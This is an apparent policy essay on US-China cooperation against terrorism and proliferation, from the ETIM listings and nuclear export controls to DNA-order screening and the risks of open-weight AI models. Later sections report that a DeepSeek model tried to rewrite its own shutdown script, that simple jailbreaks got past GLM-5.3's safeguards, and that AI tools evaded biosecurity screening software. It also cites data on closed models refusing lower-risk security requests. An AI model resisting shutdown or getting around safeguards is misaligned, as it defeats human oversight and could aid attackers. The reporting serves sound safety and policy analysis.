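The attacks of 11 September 2001 gave the United States and China a common enemy when relations were poor, five months after an American surveillance plane had collided with a Chinese fighter. Beijing soon offered "unconditional support" against terrorism. *U.S.-China Counterterrorism Cooperation* (Kan, 2010), a report for the US Congress, describes how officials from the two countries met in Washington two weeks after the attacks, and later agreed to consult twice a year and to set up a working group on terrorist finance. China also let the FBI open an office at the American embassy in Beijing, which Washington had long wanted.

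In December 2002 a senior American diplomat said the United States was sharing counterterrorism information with China "to an unprecedented extent". But China sent no troops to the American-led coalition in Afghanistan, and in 2007 an FBI official visiting Beijing was still asking for more information. Kan judges that the cooperation was limited, though it helped steady relations between the two countries.

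American assessments then grew harsher. The U.S. State Department's *Country Reports on Terrorism 2012* (2013) called China's cooperation "marginal with little reciprocity" and described Chinese police as reluctant to investigate jointly or help with suspects. China rejected a similar assessment in 2016 as inaccurate, according to the South China Morning Post's *China angered by US criticism of anti-terror fight in Xinjiang*. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, and both governments would have kept their most useful exchanges secret, so they may have cooperated more than the public record shows.

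### Who counts as a terrorist?

The two governments disagreed most about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the Xinjiang region of north-western China. Some Uyghurs want an independent state called East Turkestan, and China blames much of the violence in Xinjiang on the East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM).

In December 2001 the State Department's counterterrorism coordinator, Francis Taylor, said in Beijing that the United States did not regard "East Turkestan" forces as terrorists. In August 2002 the deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, announced in Beijing that Washington had listed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM) as a terrorist group. The United Nations added ETIM to its list in September 2002, at the request of the United States, China, Afghanistan and Kyrgyzstan.

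The evidence against ETIM was weak in places. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Press Statement on the UN Designation of The Eastern Turkistan Islamic Movement* attributed more than 200 attacks and at least 162 deaths to ETIM. China had published the same totals in January 2002 but attributed them to East Turkestan groups in general. Kan notes that the Chinese report also listed bombings in early 1998, though Xinjiang's leaders had said there were no major violent incidents that year. American officials denied that the listing was a concession and said they had their own evidence of links to al-Qaida, but Armitage had thanked China for its support in the Security Council when he announced the listing.

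The militants were real. Hasan Mahsum, leader of the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, ran a camp in Afghanistan until late 2001, and by 2005 his successor was a member of al-Qaida's leadership council, according to the US Treasury. The problem was that China put many other people in the same category. Its first list of wanted terrorists, in December 2003, included the World Uyghur Youth Congress, an exile organization. Mahsum was at the top of the list, although Pakistani soldiers had killed him two months earlier. Washington refused to list any more Uyghur groups. It also refused to hand over to China 22 Uyghurs it held at Guantánamo Bay, and by 2010 it had sent 17 of them to Albania, Bermuda, Palau and Switzerland.

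In October 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo removed ETIM from the Terrorist Exclusion List, which bars a group's members from entering the United States. Radio Free Asia's *US Drops ETIM From Terror List, Weakening China's Pretext For Xinjiang Crackdown* reports that the State Department had seen no credible evidence for over a decade that the group still existed. By then China had detained more than a million Uyghurs and members of other minorities in camps, and it defended this as counterterrorism. However, the State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2020* explains that ETIM stayed on a separate American sanctions list because the UN listing required it. The United States could not undo the joint UN listing on its own, so it continued to sanction a group that it thought had ceased to exist.

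China has had a similar complaint about Washington. The Balochistan Liberation Army, a separatist group in Pakistan, has attacked Chinese engineers there, and the United States lists it as a terrorist organization. Yet in June 2026 the United States, Britain and France blocked a request from China and Pakistan to add it to the UN list, according to Outlook India's *US Blocks Pakistan-China Bid at UN to Designate BLA, Majeed Brigade*. The UN committee deals with associates of al-Qaida and Islamic State, which may explain the refusal. China had earlier held up listings that India and the United States wanted for Pakistan-based militants.

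If the United States and China began with a shared list of names in trying to keep AI from terrorists, they would run into the same dispute. They would have a better chance of agreeing on which conduct to prohibit. Both could require AI companies to refuse and report requests for help in making a pathogen more dangerous, whoever asked. Neither government would have to accept the other's view of Uyghur exiles or Baloch separatists. However, companies could apply such a rule only to models they host.

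### China's change from supplier to treaty member

China did not oppose the spread of nuclear weapons in the 1960s and 1970s. It began exporting nuclear material without international inspection in 1981, mainly to earn foreign currency, according to an American intelligence estimate cited in the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026). China also helped Pakistan's bomb programme, cooperated with Iran on nuclear technology, and sold missiles to Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Iran. It joined the NPT in 1992, promised in 1996 not to assist nuclear facilities that inspectors could not visit, and entered the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004.

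Pan's *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy* explains that American inducements played a large part in China's decision to tighten its nuclear export controls. China wanted to buy American reactors. When it emerged in 1996 that a Chinese state company had sold Pakistan ring magnets, which are centrifuge components, Washington demanded stronger export controls before it would allow nuclear trade. American experts then advised China on its new rules and helped train the officials who would enforce them.

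Both sides gained, as they had from the purchase of Russian uranium. China got access to technology, and the American company Westinghouse got orders for a new reactor it had failed to sell elsewhere. China probably had other motives too, such as wanting to be recognised as a responsible power. Even so, this case is the strongest evidence that the United States can change Chinese behaviour on proliferation by offering something in return.

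According to American reports, the Chinese government itself has stopped transferring nuclear technology and complete missile systems, but Chinese companies still sell missile parts and materials. The United States raised a number of cases with China in 2022, and most remained unresolved a year later. In April 2026 the State Department called entities in China the main source of equipment and technology for Iran's ballistic missiles.

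Vann Van Diepen, a former American nonproliferation official, said in 2017 that China had not devoted the effort needed to stop such sales, and that after 20 years "it becomes a choice". States that shelter hackers face a similar complaint. Van Diepen's criticism may be fair, but enforcement is hard in an economy with so many exporters. Even governments that opposed A. Q. Khan's work failed to stop companies in their countries from selling him a great deal.

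The inducement is also much weaker now. In 2018 the United States heavily restricted civilian nuclear exports to China, citing theft of technology and possible military use. China has used the export-control system it built with American help to threaten limits on rare earths, minerals that American manufacturers need. A country can use a system for tracking sensitive goods in a trade war as well as in joint efforts to keep those goods from terrorists and third states, so each power has some reason to hesitate before helping the other build one.

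### North Korea

North Korea's nuclear programme was the most ambitious test of cooperation. From August 2003 China hosted and chaired the Six-Party Talks, which also included the United States, Russia, Japan and the two Koreas. In September 2005 all six committed to the "verifiable denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula", as the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Talks Achieve Breakthrough* reports. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. NTI's *Obama's North Korea Policy* reports that it later shut down and disabled important plants at its Yongbyon complex and blew up a cooling tower. But North Korea left the talks in 2009, and by September 2017 it had carried out six nuclear tests.

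China voted for every round of UN sanctions over those tests, including a ban on North Korean coal exports and a cap on oil supplies, though it enforced them unevenly. Beijing dislikes a nuclear North Korea but also fears the country's collapse, which could send refugees across the border and bring American troops closer to China. Sanctions severe enough to threaten the North Korean government would therefore hurt China more than they would hurt the United States. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed further sanctions.

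When President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the White House announced that they had "confirmed their shared goal to denuclearize North Korea". The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) reports that Chinese statements did not confirm this. The association's *Trump, Xi Said Committed to North Korea Denuclearization* notes that China had already been moving away from such language. The first thing to check in a joint announcement on AI is whether both governments published the same wording.

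### The Beijing centre and the African reactors

In January 2011 Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao agreed to build a nuclear security training centre near Beijing. It opened in March 2016 with room to train about 2,000 people a year from China and other Asia-Pacific countries, according to Xinhua's *China-US nuclear security center goes online* (2016). The two sides trusted each other enough that the US Energy Department obtained an exception to American law to send the centre a tiny amount of plutonium for calibrating instruments, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *U.S.-China Mission Rushes Bomb-Grade Nuclear Fuel Out of Africa* (2017).

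This work left out China's military stocks, which the Belfer Center's *Towards Deeper U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation* suggests matter most. The two countries' weapons laboratories ran exchanges in the 1990s, until a US House committee accused China in 1999 of using them to steal bomb designs. Experts at Stanford found no evidence that Chinese visitors had abused their access, but the exchanges ended, and China has since wanted an apology before restarting them. The Americans had also learned a lot from the exchanges. Pan writes that what they saw of China's test tunnels later let the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely.

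Work in other countries went better. China had supplied small research reactors to Ghana, Nigeria, Iran, Pakistan and Syria, each fuelled by about a kilogram of bomb-grade uranium. Research reactors often stand on university campuses with little security. In 2009 the United States and China agreed to convert the Chinese models to fuel that cannot be used directly in a bomb. Under the deal, the United States would pay $1.7 million and build a facility in China for testing the new fuel, and China would pay for the conversions (Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress, 2020, *The Little Known Success Story of U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation*).

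Scientists use these reactors for the neutrons they produce, and less enriched fuel normally produces fewer. The engineers cut the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the reaction, from 90% to 13%, and kept the reactors useful by putting almost ten times as much uranium into the core. The new core held nearly 40% more uranium-235 than the old one and performed the same. They tested a prototype in China in 2016 and converted Ghana's reactor in July 2017. The old core flew back to China that August, under armed escort to the airport. Nigeria's core followed in 2018, and NNSA (2018) counted Nigeria as the 33rd country to give up all its highly enriched uranium.

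This project is the clearest success in the record, but a small one. A simple bomb needs roughly 25 kg of material, more than the fuel from all five countries combined. As of June 2020, the work had still not been done at the reactors in Iran, Pakistan and Syria, where the politics was hardest. The project worked because China was dealing with its own exports, the host countries kept working reactors and nobody had to reveal a secret. The United States and China could likewise each take responsibility for the AI services their companies sell abroad.

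Official nuclear security work has since stopped. NTI (2026), an American non-profit, reports that strategic competition has "derailed" it. American and Chinese experts still met at the Beijing centre in July 2026 for unofficial talks that NTI helped organize.

### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to benefit its own companies. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage. They also promised to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, and they set up regular ministerial talks and a hotline. Xi had strong reasons to agree, because American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in 2014 and Washington was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies just before his visit.

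The promise about trade secrets limited what the two powers did to each other, so it was closer to arms control than to joint denial. Cooperation on cybercrime was closer to joint denial, and Chinese police reportedly arrested a few hackers the Americans had identified. But there was better evidence of compliance with the trade-secrets promise, because private companies could watch their customers' networks.

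The security company FireEye studied 72 groups it suspected of working from China and reported in June 2016 that their successful break-ins had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. At the time, Xi was reorganizing the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which may have stopped officers from hacking for private profit. Some of the remaining hackers may also have become harder to detect.

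Whatever the agreement contributed did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China was well outside the agreement's terms. A month later American prosecutors charged two men with stealing data from dozens of companies in a campaign tied to China's Ministry of State Security. The Justice Department called this a breach of the agreement, and China denied the accusation. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so the threat of sanctions that had helped produce the agreement had less effect.

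The wording made violations hard to prove. It permitted stealing a jet engine design for the air force but not for an airliner manufacturer, so an accuser had to show who had received the design and why. An agreement on AI would be easier to check if it prohibited something visible from outside, such as releasing a model that fails an agreed safety test, whatever the developer's purpose.

### Cooperation as leverage

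On 5 August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on climate change, illegal drugs, transnational crime, legal assistance in criminal cases and the return of illegal migrants. Several of these areas concerned threats from non-state actors, and none was related to Taiwan.

China chose to suspend cooperation that the United States wanted, including on drugs. Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that Mexican gangs make largely from Chinese chemicals, was killing large numbers of Americans, while China had no comparable epidemic. Cooperation on drugs resumed after Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023, when Washington also lifted trade restrictions on a Chinese police forensic institute. In July 2024 China suspended talks on arms control and nonproliferation over American weapons sales to Taiwan, according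 to AFP's *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024).

A government gains leverage by suspending cooperation only if the other side values that cooperation more. Suspending work on a danger that both sides fear equally would hurt both, although a government might still do it to show anger. Some forms of cooperation are also easier to suspend than others. The new channel for AI incidents is vulnerable because Beijing can stop answering calls in a day. A law that each country applies to its own companies would stay in force during a quarrel unless that country repealed it.

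### Disease control before 2020

China at first concealed the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. Over the following decade, the US and Chinese disease-control agencies built a partnership in which American specialists worked in Beijing and helped train Chinese field epidemiologists. When a new bird flu, H7N9, began infecting people in 2013, Chinese scientists quickly published its genetic sequence and shared samples abroad. Both countries sent medical teams to West Africa during the Ebola epidemic of 2014–15.

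The partnership had shrunk well before COVID-19. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the US disease-control agency had cut its staff in China from about 47 to 14 in three years. In 2019 Washington also ended the post of an American adviser inside the agency's Chinese counterpart. China had also pulled back, withholding new H7N9 samples from American laboratories for more than a year, the New York Times reported in 2018.

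When the coronavirus appeared in Wuhan, fewer Americans had Chinese colleagues they could call. More contact might not have helped much, since Chinese authorities were restricting what their scientists could publish. But an adviser who already works alongside Chinese colleagues will hear some things that a formal request would not reveal. The later dispute over the origin of COVID-19 made it harder to restore such arrangements.

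### The February 2026 biosecurity statement

Experts have gone further than their governments. After unofficial talks in Beijing in November 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) agreed on seven requests to the international community. The first column below summarizes their *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026).

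| Request | What governments would still have to settle |
|---|---|
| 1. Make preventing misuse of biology by non-state actors a shared priority | Any specific action or budget |
| 2. Join international work to assess new biological risks, including those from AI | How much each side reveals about the attacks it fears |
| 3. Invest in biosecurity, including safeguards for AI used in biology | Which AI tools need safeguards, and who tests them |
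| 4. Make screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders and customers mandatory | Which sequences and buyers to check, and the penalties |
| 5. Help experts write joint standards for overseeing research that could also cause harm | Whether the standards bind anyone |
| 6. Develop rules against "mirror life", which nobody should ever create | Where permitted research ends |
| 7. Train future biosecurity specialists through exchanges and workshops | Visas, and official suspicion of scientific contacts |

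Mirror life means organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Scientists fear that immune systems would not recognize them. Nobody can make such an organism yet, so the two governments would give up little by agreeing to a ban now, and they could do so before any laboratory or company had a stake in the technology. The fourth request would do more to reduce present dangers, and it is the only one that names a specific legal duty for companies.

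No government signed the statement. CACDA has close links to the Chinese government, so Beijing probably had no strong objection, but that is a much weaker commitment than passing a law. Tsinghua University scholars Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) express similar concerns in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, which lists biological misuse of AI and the use of AI by terrorist organizations among the dangers that neither country can handle alone. In the Brookings exchange that Chan opened, Michael O'Hanlon also recommends screening people who want advanced DNA synthesis tools.

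### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories routinely order DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence. An attacker who wanted to build a pathogen from its published genetic code would need such DNA, even if AI helped with the design. Because few companies supply it, they are a chokepoint.

A company that screens DNA orders first checks who the customer is, whether the institution exists and whether the person works there. Software then compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous organisms and toxins. If it finds a close match, a biologist looks at the order and may ask what the DNA is for. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, while a customer with no laboratory would have trouble explaining the same order. The company can refuse the sale and tell the authorities.

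To illustrate the workload with invented figures, suppose that companies receive a million orders a year, ten of them from would-be attackers, and that the software flags all ten along with 1% of the harmless orders. Staff must then review about 10,000 alerts. At half an hour each, this takes 5,000 hours, or about three full-time employees. That is a small burden for a whole industry, but a company that pays for these reviews can still lose business to one that does not.

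The United States has relied mainly on voluntary guidance. In 2024 the White House issued a framework under which federally funded researchers would buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. A similar replacement would still not cover privately funded buyers. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would legally require sellers to screen.

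China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, requires buyers to register purchases of listed equipment and biological agents, and prohibits individuals from owning them. This gives the government a firm legal basis for controlling customers, but the law does not specifically require companies to screen DNA orders. In both China and the United States, much of the screening so far has been voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that includes companies with operations in China, follow a common screening protocol and are thought to account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

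That leaves a fifth of capacity where an attacker might find a seller that does not screen orders, which is another case of safety arbitrage. A buyer can also split an order among several companies. Laboratories can increasingly make DNA on their own benchtop machines, so the manufacturers of these machines would need to build in checks too. Screening does not stop someone from collecting a pathogen from nature or stealing one from a laboratory, and it may miss a trusted scientist who has a plausible reason to order.

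In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI design tools could rewrite harmful proteins so that some screening software no longer recognized the DNA that codes for them. The team worked with the software's developers to fix this before publishing, and the updated programs caught most but not all of the redesigned proteins. Nobody had made the proteins, so it is unclear how many would have been dangerous. The software will need similar fixes as the design tools improve.

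Despite these gaps, screening suits two rivals better than most forms of joint denial, because each would regulate only its own companies. Both are exposed to contagious disease, so each mainly needs confidence that the other is screening too. They could build that confidence by letting an agreed outside body place test orders with companies in both countries and publish only how many the companies caught.

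The databases are sensitive because a list of the most dangerous sequences could guide an attacker. Companies also want to keep their customers' designs secret. Cryptographers in the United States, China and Denmark have worked on these problems for SecureDNA, a free screening system that compares orders with its database in encrypted form. Companies in third states would remain a problem, but if the United States and China both required screening at home, they could also refuse to export synthesis machines and the chemicals for them to any foreign company that did not screen.

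## Open-weight models as a limit on joint denial

A company that has published the weights of a dangerous model can't take them back, whereas a government can tighten a weak law on screening DNA orders. The best open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed ones overall, and six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. American companies that restrict a closed model therefore delay outsiders from getting something similar by some months, and the length of the delay depends largely on what Chinese companies release.

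### Why a release is permanent

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the control that hosting gives it, because people can share copies and run them on private systems that nobody monitors.

Filters that check questions and answers run on the developer's servers, so they don't come with the download. In a test by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% with them (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). The test didn't involve terrorism, but it suggests how much the filters can matter. A model's trained refusals do come with the weights, but further training can often remove them easily.

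Openness also has benefits. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to anyone, and researchers can study how open models work. Security staff may need an open model because closed models refuse their requests. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested seven closed models and found that five refused every request to demonstrate or exploit a software flaw, including 157 lower-risk requests for demonstrations.

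### How far behind are open models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), measures an open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first matched its overall score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

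The leading open-weight model in cybersecurity is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares it with closed models on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Other estimates of the gap between open and closed models come from *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 tests; Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*; and *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

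| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability | 93 days |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability, average since January | 4 months |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 only | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |

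The choice of test explains much of the spread in the estimates. A model's score on a public test can be inflated because its developers trained it for that test or because the answers ended up in its training data. On a public set of programming problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 81%. On an unpublished test that CAISI wrote, in which models rewrite a program in another language, the scores were 42% and 78%. The second test may just be harder for GLM-5.2, but the much larger gap is a reason to distrust the shorter estimates.

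CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was less far behind in hacking than in other skills, so open models do not always lag most in hacking. UK AISI measured a lag of four months for the same model on short hacking tasks and just under seven months on a long attack against a simulated network, where a model has to keep to a plan through many steps.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, but developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Defenders with early access to a restricted model could therefore have more than 93 days to prepare.

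### What a few months buy

Raschka's figures also suggest that China currently controls the lag. If American companies stopped releasing open models, it would stay at 93 days, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is Chinese. If only Chinese companies had stopped, and had done so before releasing their current leading models, Ergo would set the lag at 177 days, 12 weeks longer. If both countries' companies stopped, the lag would depend on developers elsewhere and could become much longer. Each country would therefore gain more from restricting open models if the other did too, but at present the United States needs China's restraint far more than the reverse.

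If organizations fix 15% of the machines that still have a certain flaw each month, they will have fixed 39% of the machines that had it at the start after three months and 62% after six. An extra 12 weeks would therefore protect almost a quarter of the machines, provided that the flaw has a patch and people install it.

Published security fixes also help attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 a set of security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. The model produced working attacks on six recent releases for about $1,000 each. Software makers will have to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, because an open model can already do this and a longer lag before open models catch up wouldn't help.

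The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview gained less time than Anthropic had expected, because Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.3 only four months later. In September, Anthropic researchers wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that GLM-5.3 is also strong at building complete cyberattacks by itself, and that simple techniques got around its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but other testers also rate the model highly. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, though behind the leading closed ones.

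Some security specialists have concluded that denial is no longer possible for cyber capabilities. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* reads the Five Eyes agencies' warning about AI and hackers as an admission that they can no longer confine these capabilities to well-meaning users. That conclusion is nearly right for the capabilities models had in early 2026, but not yet for those of GPT-6.2 Astra, which can take over a far better-defended network than the first one Mythos Preview beat.

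In biology, a delay is useful mainly if governments spend the time on physical controls, such as the screening of DNA orders.

### Tests of Chinese models

*Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation which found that Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, refused requests for help making biological weapons less reliably than American models do. CAISI's later test of GLM-5.2 shows in more detail when a Chinese open model refuses and when it helps.

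CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. It gave the model 30 openly malicious hacking requests, first plainly and then with publicly known jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around refusals). GLM-5.2 refused most of them either way. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a browser component, which CAISI presented without the malicious framing. It answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

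CAISI did not check whether the biological answers were correct, so its test measured whether the model would help, not how much uplift that help would give. It also left the model's trained refusals in place, though an attacker could remove them. The American models were tested with the outer filters that ordinary users encounter, so the comparison reflects what people get from each supplier. SaferAI, a non-profit, reported a worse result for GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The wording of the requests may explain the difference, since CAISI found that the model's refusals depended heavily on whether a request openly stated a bad purpose.

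Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, before the weights were released, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, it reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. It gained full control of the target in none of 41 exploit tasks, while the best models succeeded in about 20. These results gave little reason to hold back the weights, and neither government could have ordered a Chinese company to do so. The assessment does show that outsiders can test a model in the days between its launch and the release of its weights.

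UK AISI tests models that are likely to be the leading open-weight ones, and in 2026 those have been Chinese. Its results therefore don't show whether Amazon's Ergo would refuse more often. The answer matters little to a determined attacker, because further training can weaken an American model's refusals too.

### What the two governments want

President Xi Jinping said in July 2026, "We must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing," but in the same speech he called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. Open models have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, and they bring start-ups attention from investors and skilled staff. They also suit companies that are short of chips, because others supply the computers that run the models.

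Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to stop open releases, since the state already watches the Chinese internet closely. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely reason. If he is right, a cyberattack on a Chinese bank that used a Chinese open model might change Beijing's policy faster than American arguments would.

Chinese rules have so far concentrated on services for the public in China. The main generative AI regulation, from 2023, does little about foreigners who download a model and run it abroad. In September 2025, a national standards committee warned in the second version of its AI safety framework that AI could help people gain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but the framework is not legally binding.

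Beijing has also considered limiting overseas access to China's best models, and officials discussed this with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). A proposal for new export controls followed in the autumn. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column, interprets the proposal as a sign that Beijing could cut off the supply of models but isn't doing so now. The July discussions were about national security and control of Chinese technology, not about terrorists. Export licensing could still serve either purpose and would give Beijing a legal means of keeping a joint promise.

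American policy is divided too. *Red Lines* (2026) calls advanced Chinese AI, much of it open-weight, a serious and growing threat to US national security. But the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 credited open models with "geostrategic value" and promised a supportive environment for them. In the summer of 2026, policymakers in Washington debated a ban on open models and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

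MacCarthy and Schonander argue against using talks on AI risk to press China to restrict open models. Beijing would see the pressure as a hidden attempt to hold back its industry, and Washington would be demanding something it does not require of its own companies. They would rather have technical experts compare ways to test models before release and to make open models safer. They also reject a trade in which China limits its open models in return for better American chips.

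They are probably right about a general demand for less openness. A rule that covered only the few models above an agreed level of danger, and applied to Amazon as well as Moonshot, would be harder to dismiss as an attack on Chinese industry. But most of the burden would still fall on Chinese companies as long as they lead in open-weight models, so Beijing might want something in return, and comparing test methods offers it very little.

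### The dispute over distillation

American complaints about distillation, or training one model on another's answers, make such a rule harder to negotiate. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, and said that Chinese companies gained access partly by buying premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and attributed the country's progress to its own work (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026).

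If a company distils a closed American model and publishes the weights of the resulting model, anyone can use some of the closed model's capabilities without the American company's supervision. The danger is probably greater in cyber than in biology. Answers to harmless programming questions can teach a model skills that are also useful for hacking, whereas a closed model that refuses dangerous biology questions gives the company distilling it fewer dangerous answers to train on.

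Nobody outside the companies knows how much of China's AI progress depends on distilling American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they rely on distillation. If distillation explains most of their progress, blocking it would lengthen China's lag and so help keep dangerous capabilities from outsiders, but if their own research matters more, blocking it would mainly protect American sales. American companies have good commercial reasons to prefer the first explanation, and Beijing has equally good reasons to deny it. The two governments could agree on what nobody should release without settling this dispute, because a dangerous open model is just as dangerous whether or not it was distilled.

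### Possible rules for release

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy on when it will release weights. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open model and with the leading closed ones, as 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai:

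| Level | Ability in a risk area | Condition for releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, below the leading closed ones | Extra risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | As for L2, and the remaining risk must be clearly below DeepSeek's red lines |

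Before releasing any model, DeepSeek will test it without the server-side filters, which is the right test for weights that anyone can download. The weakness is that the levels depend on what other models can do. For example, a model that scores 60 for hacking would be L2 if the best open model scored 55 and the best closed one 80. If another company then released an open model that scored 65, a new DeepSeek model with a score of 60 would be only L1, although it could do just as much harm. This makes some sense, since withholding a model achieves little when a stronger one is freely available. But if every company followed the same policy, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest.

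By Toner's reasoning, two governments trying to deny a particular ability to terrorists would need a fixed threshold instead. DeepSeek's red lines are closer to a fixed threshold, but ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis of the most capable models. 刘 adds that it is unclear whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

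A common threshold would be easier to check than most agreements on AI, because a company can't release weights secretly to the whole world. Anyone could download the model and repeat the test. By then it would be too late to stop that release, but a company that had cheated would be caught, and the governments could correct a test that had missed something. Agreeing on the tests would be harder than checking compliance, above all in biology, where the questions are most sensitive.

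China would lose less from staged release than from a ban. Moonshot planned a gap of 11 days between launching Kimi K3 and publishing its weights, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners examined the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is too short for most organizations to find and patch their flaws. Three months would be far more useful, but by then customers might have moved to a newer closed model. Companies would accept a three-month delay more readily if their competitors in both countries had to wait too.

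Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models, and the UK institute filtered biological material from the training data of fairly small models. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of related text. But they could still use the missing information if someone put it in the question, so filtering offers less protection against a trained biologist with the right papers. It is also a poor defence against hacking, which draws on ordinary programming skill that no developer would want to remove.

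None of these rules affects models that people have already downloaded. For those, governments have to rely on controls outside the model, such as DNA screening and faster patching. They could also require cloud companies to filter dangerous requests to the open models they run for customers. This would reach many users, because the largest models need expensive hardware, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who runs the model privately on owned or rented hardware.

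## AI chip controls aimed at third states and non-state actors

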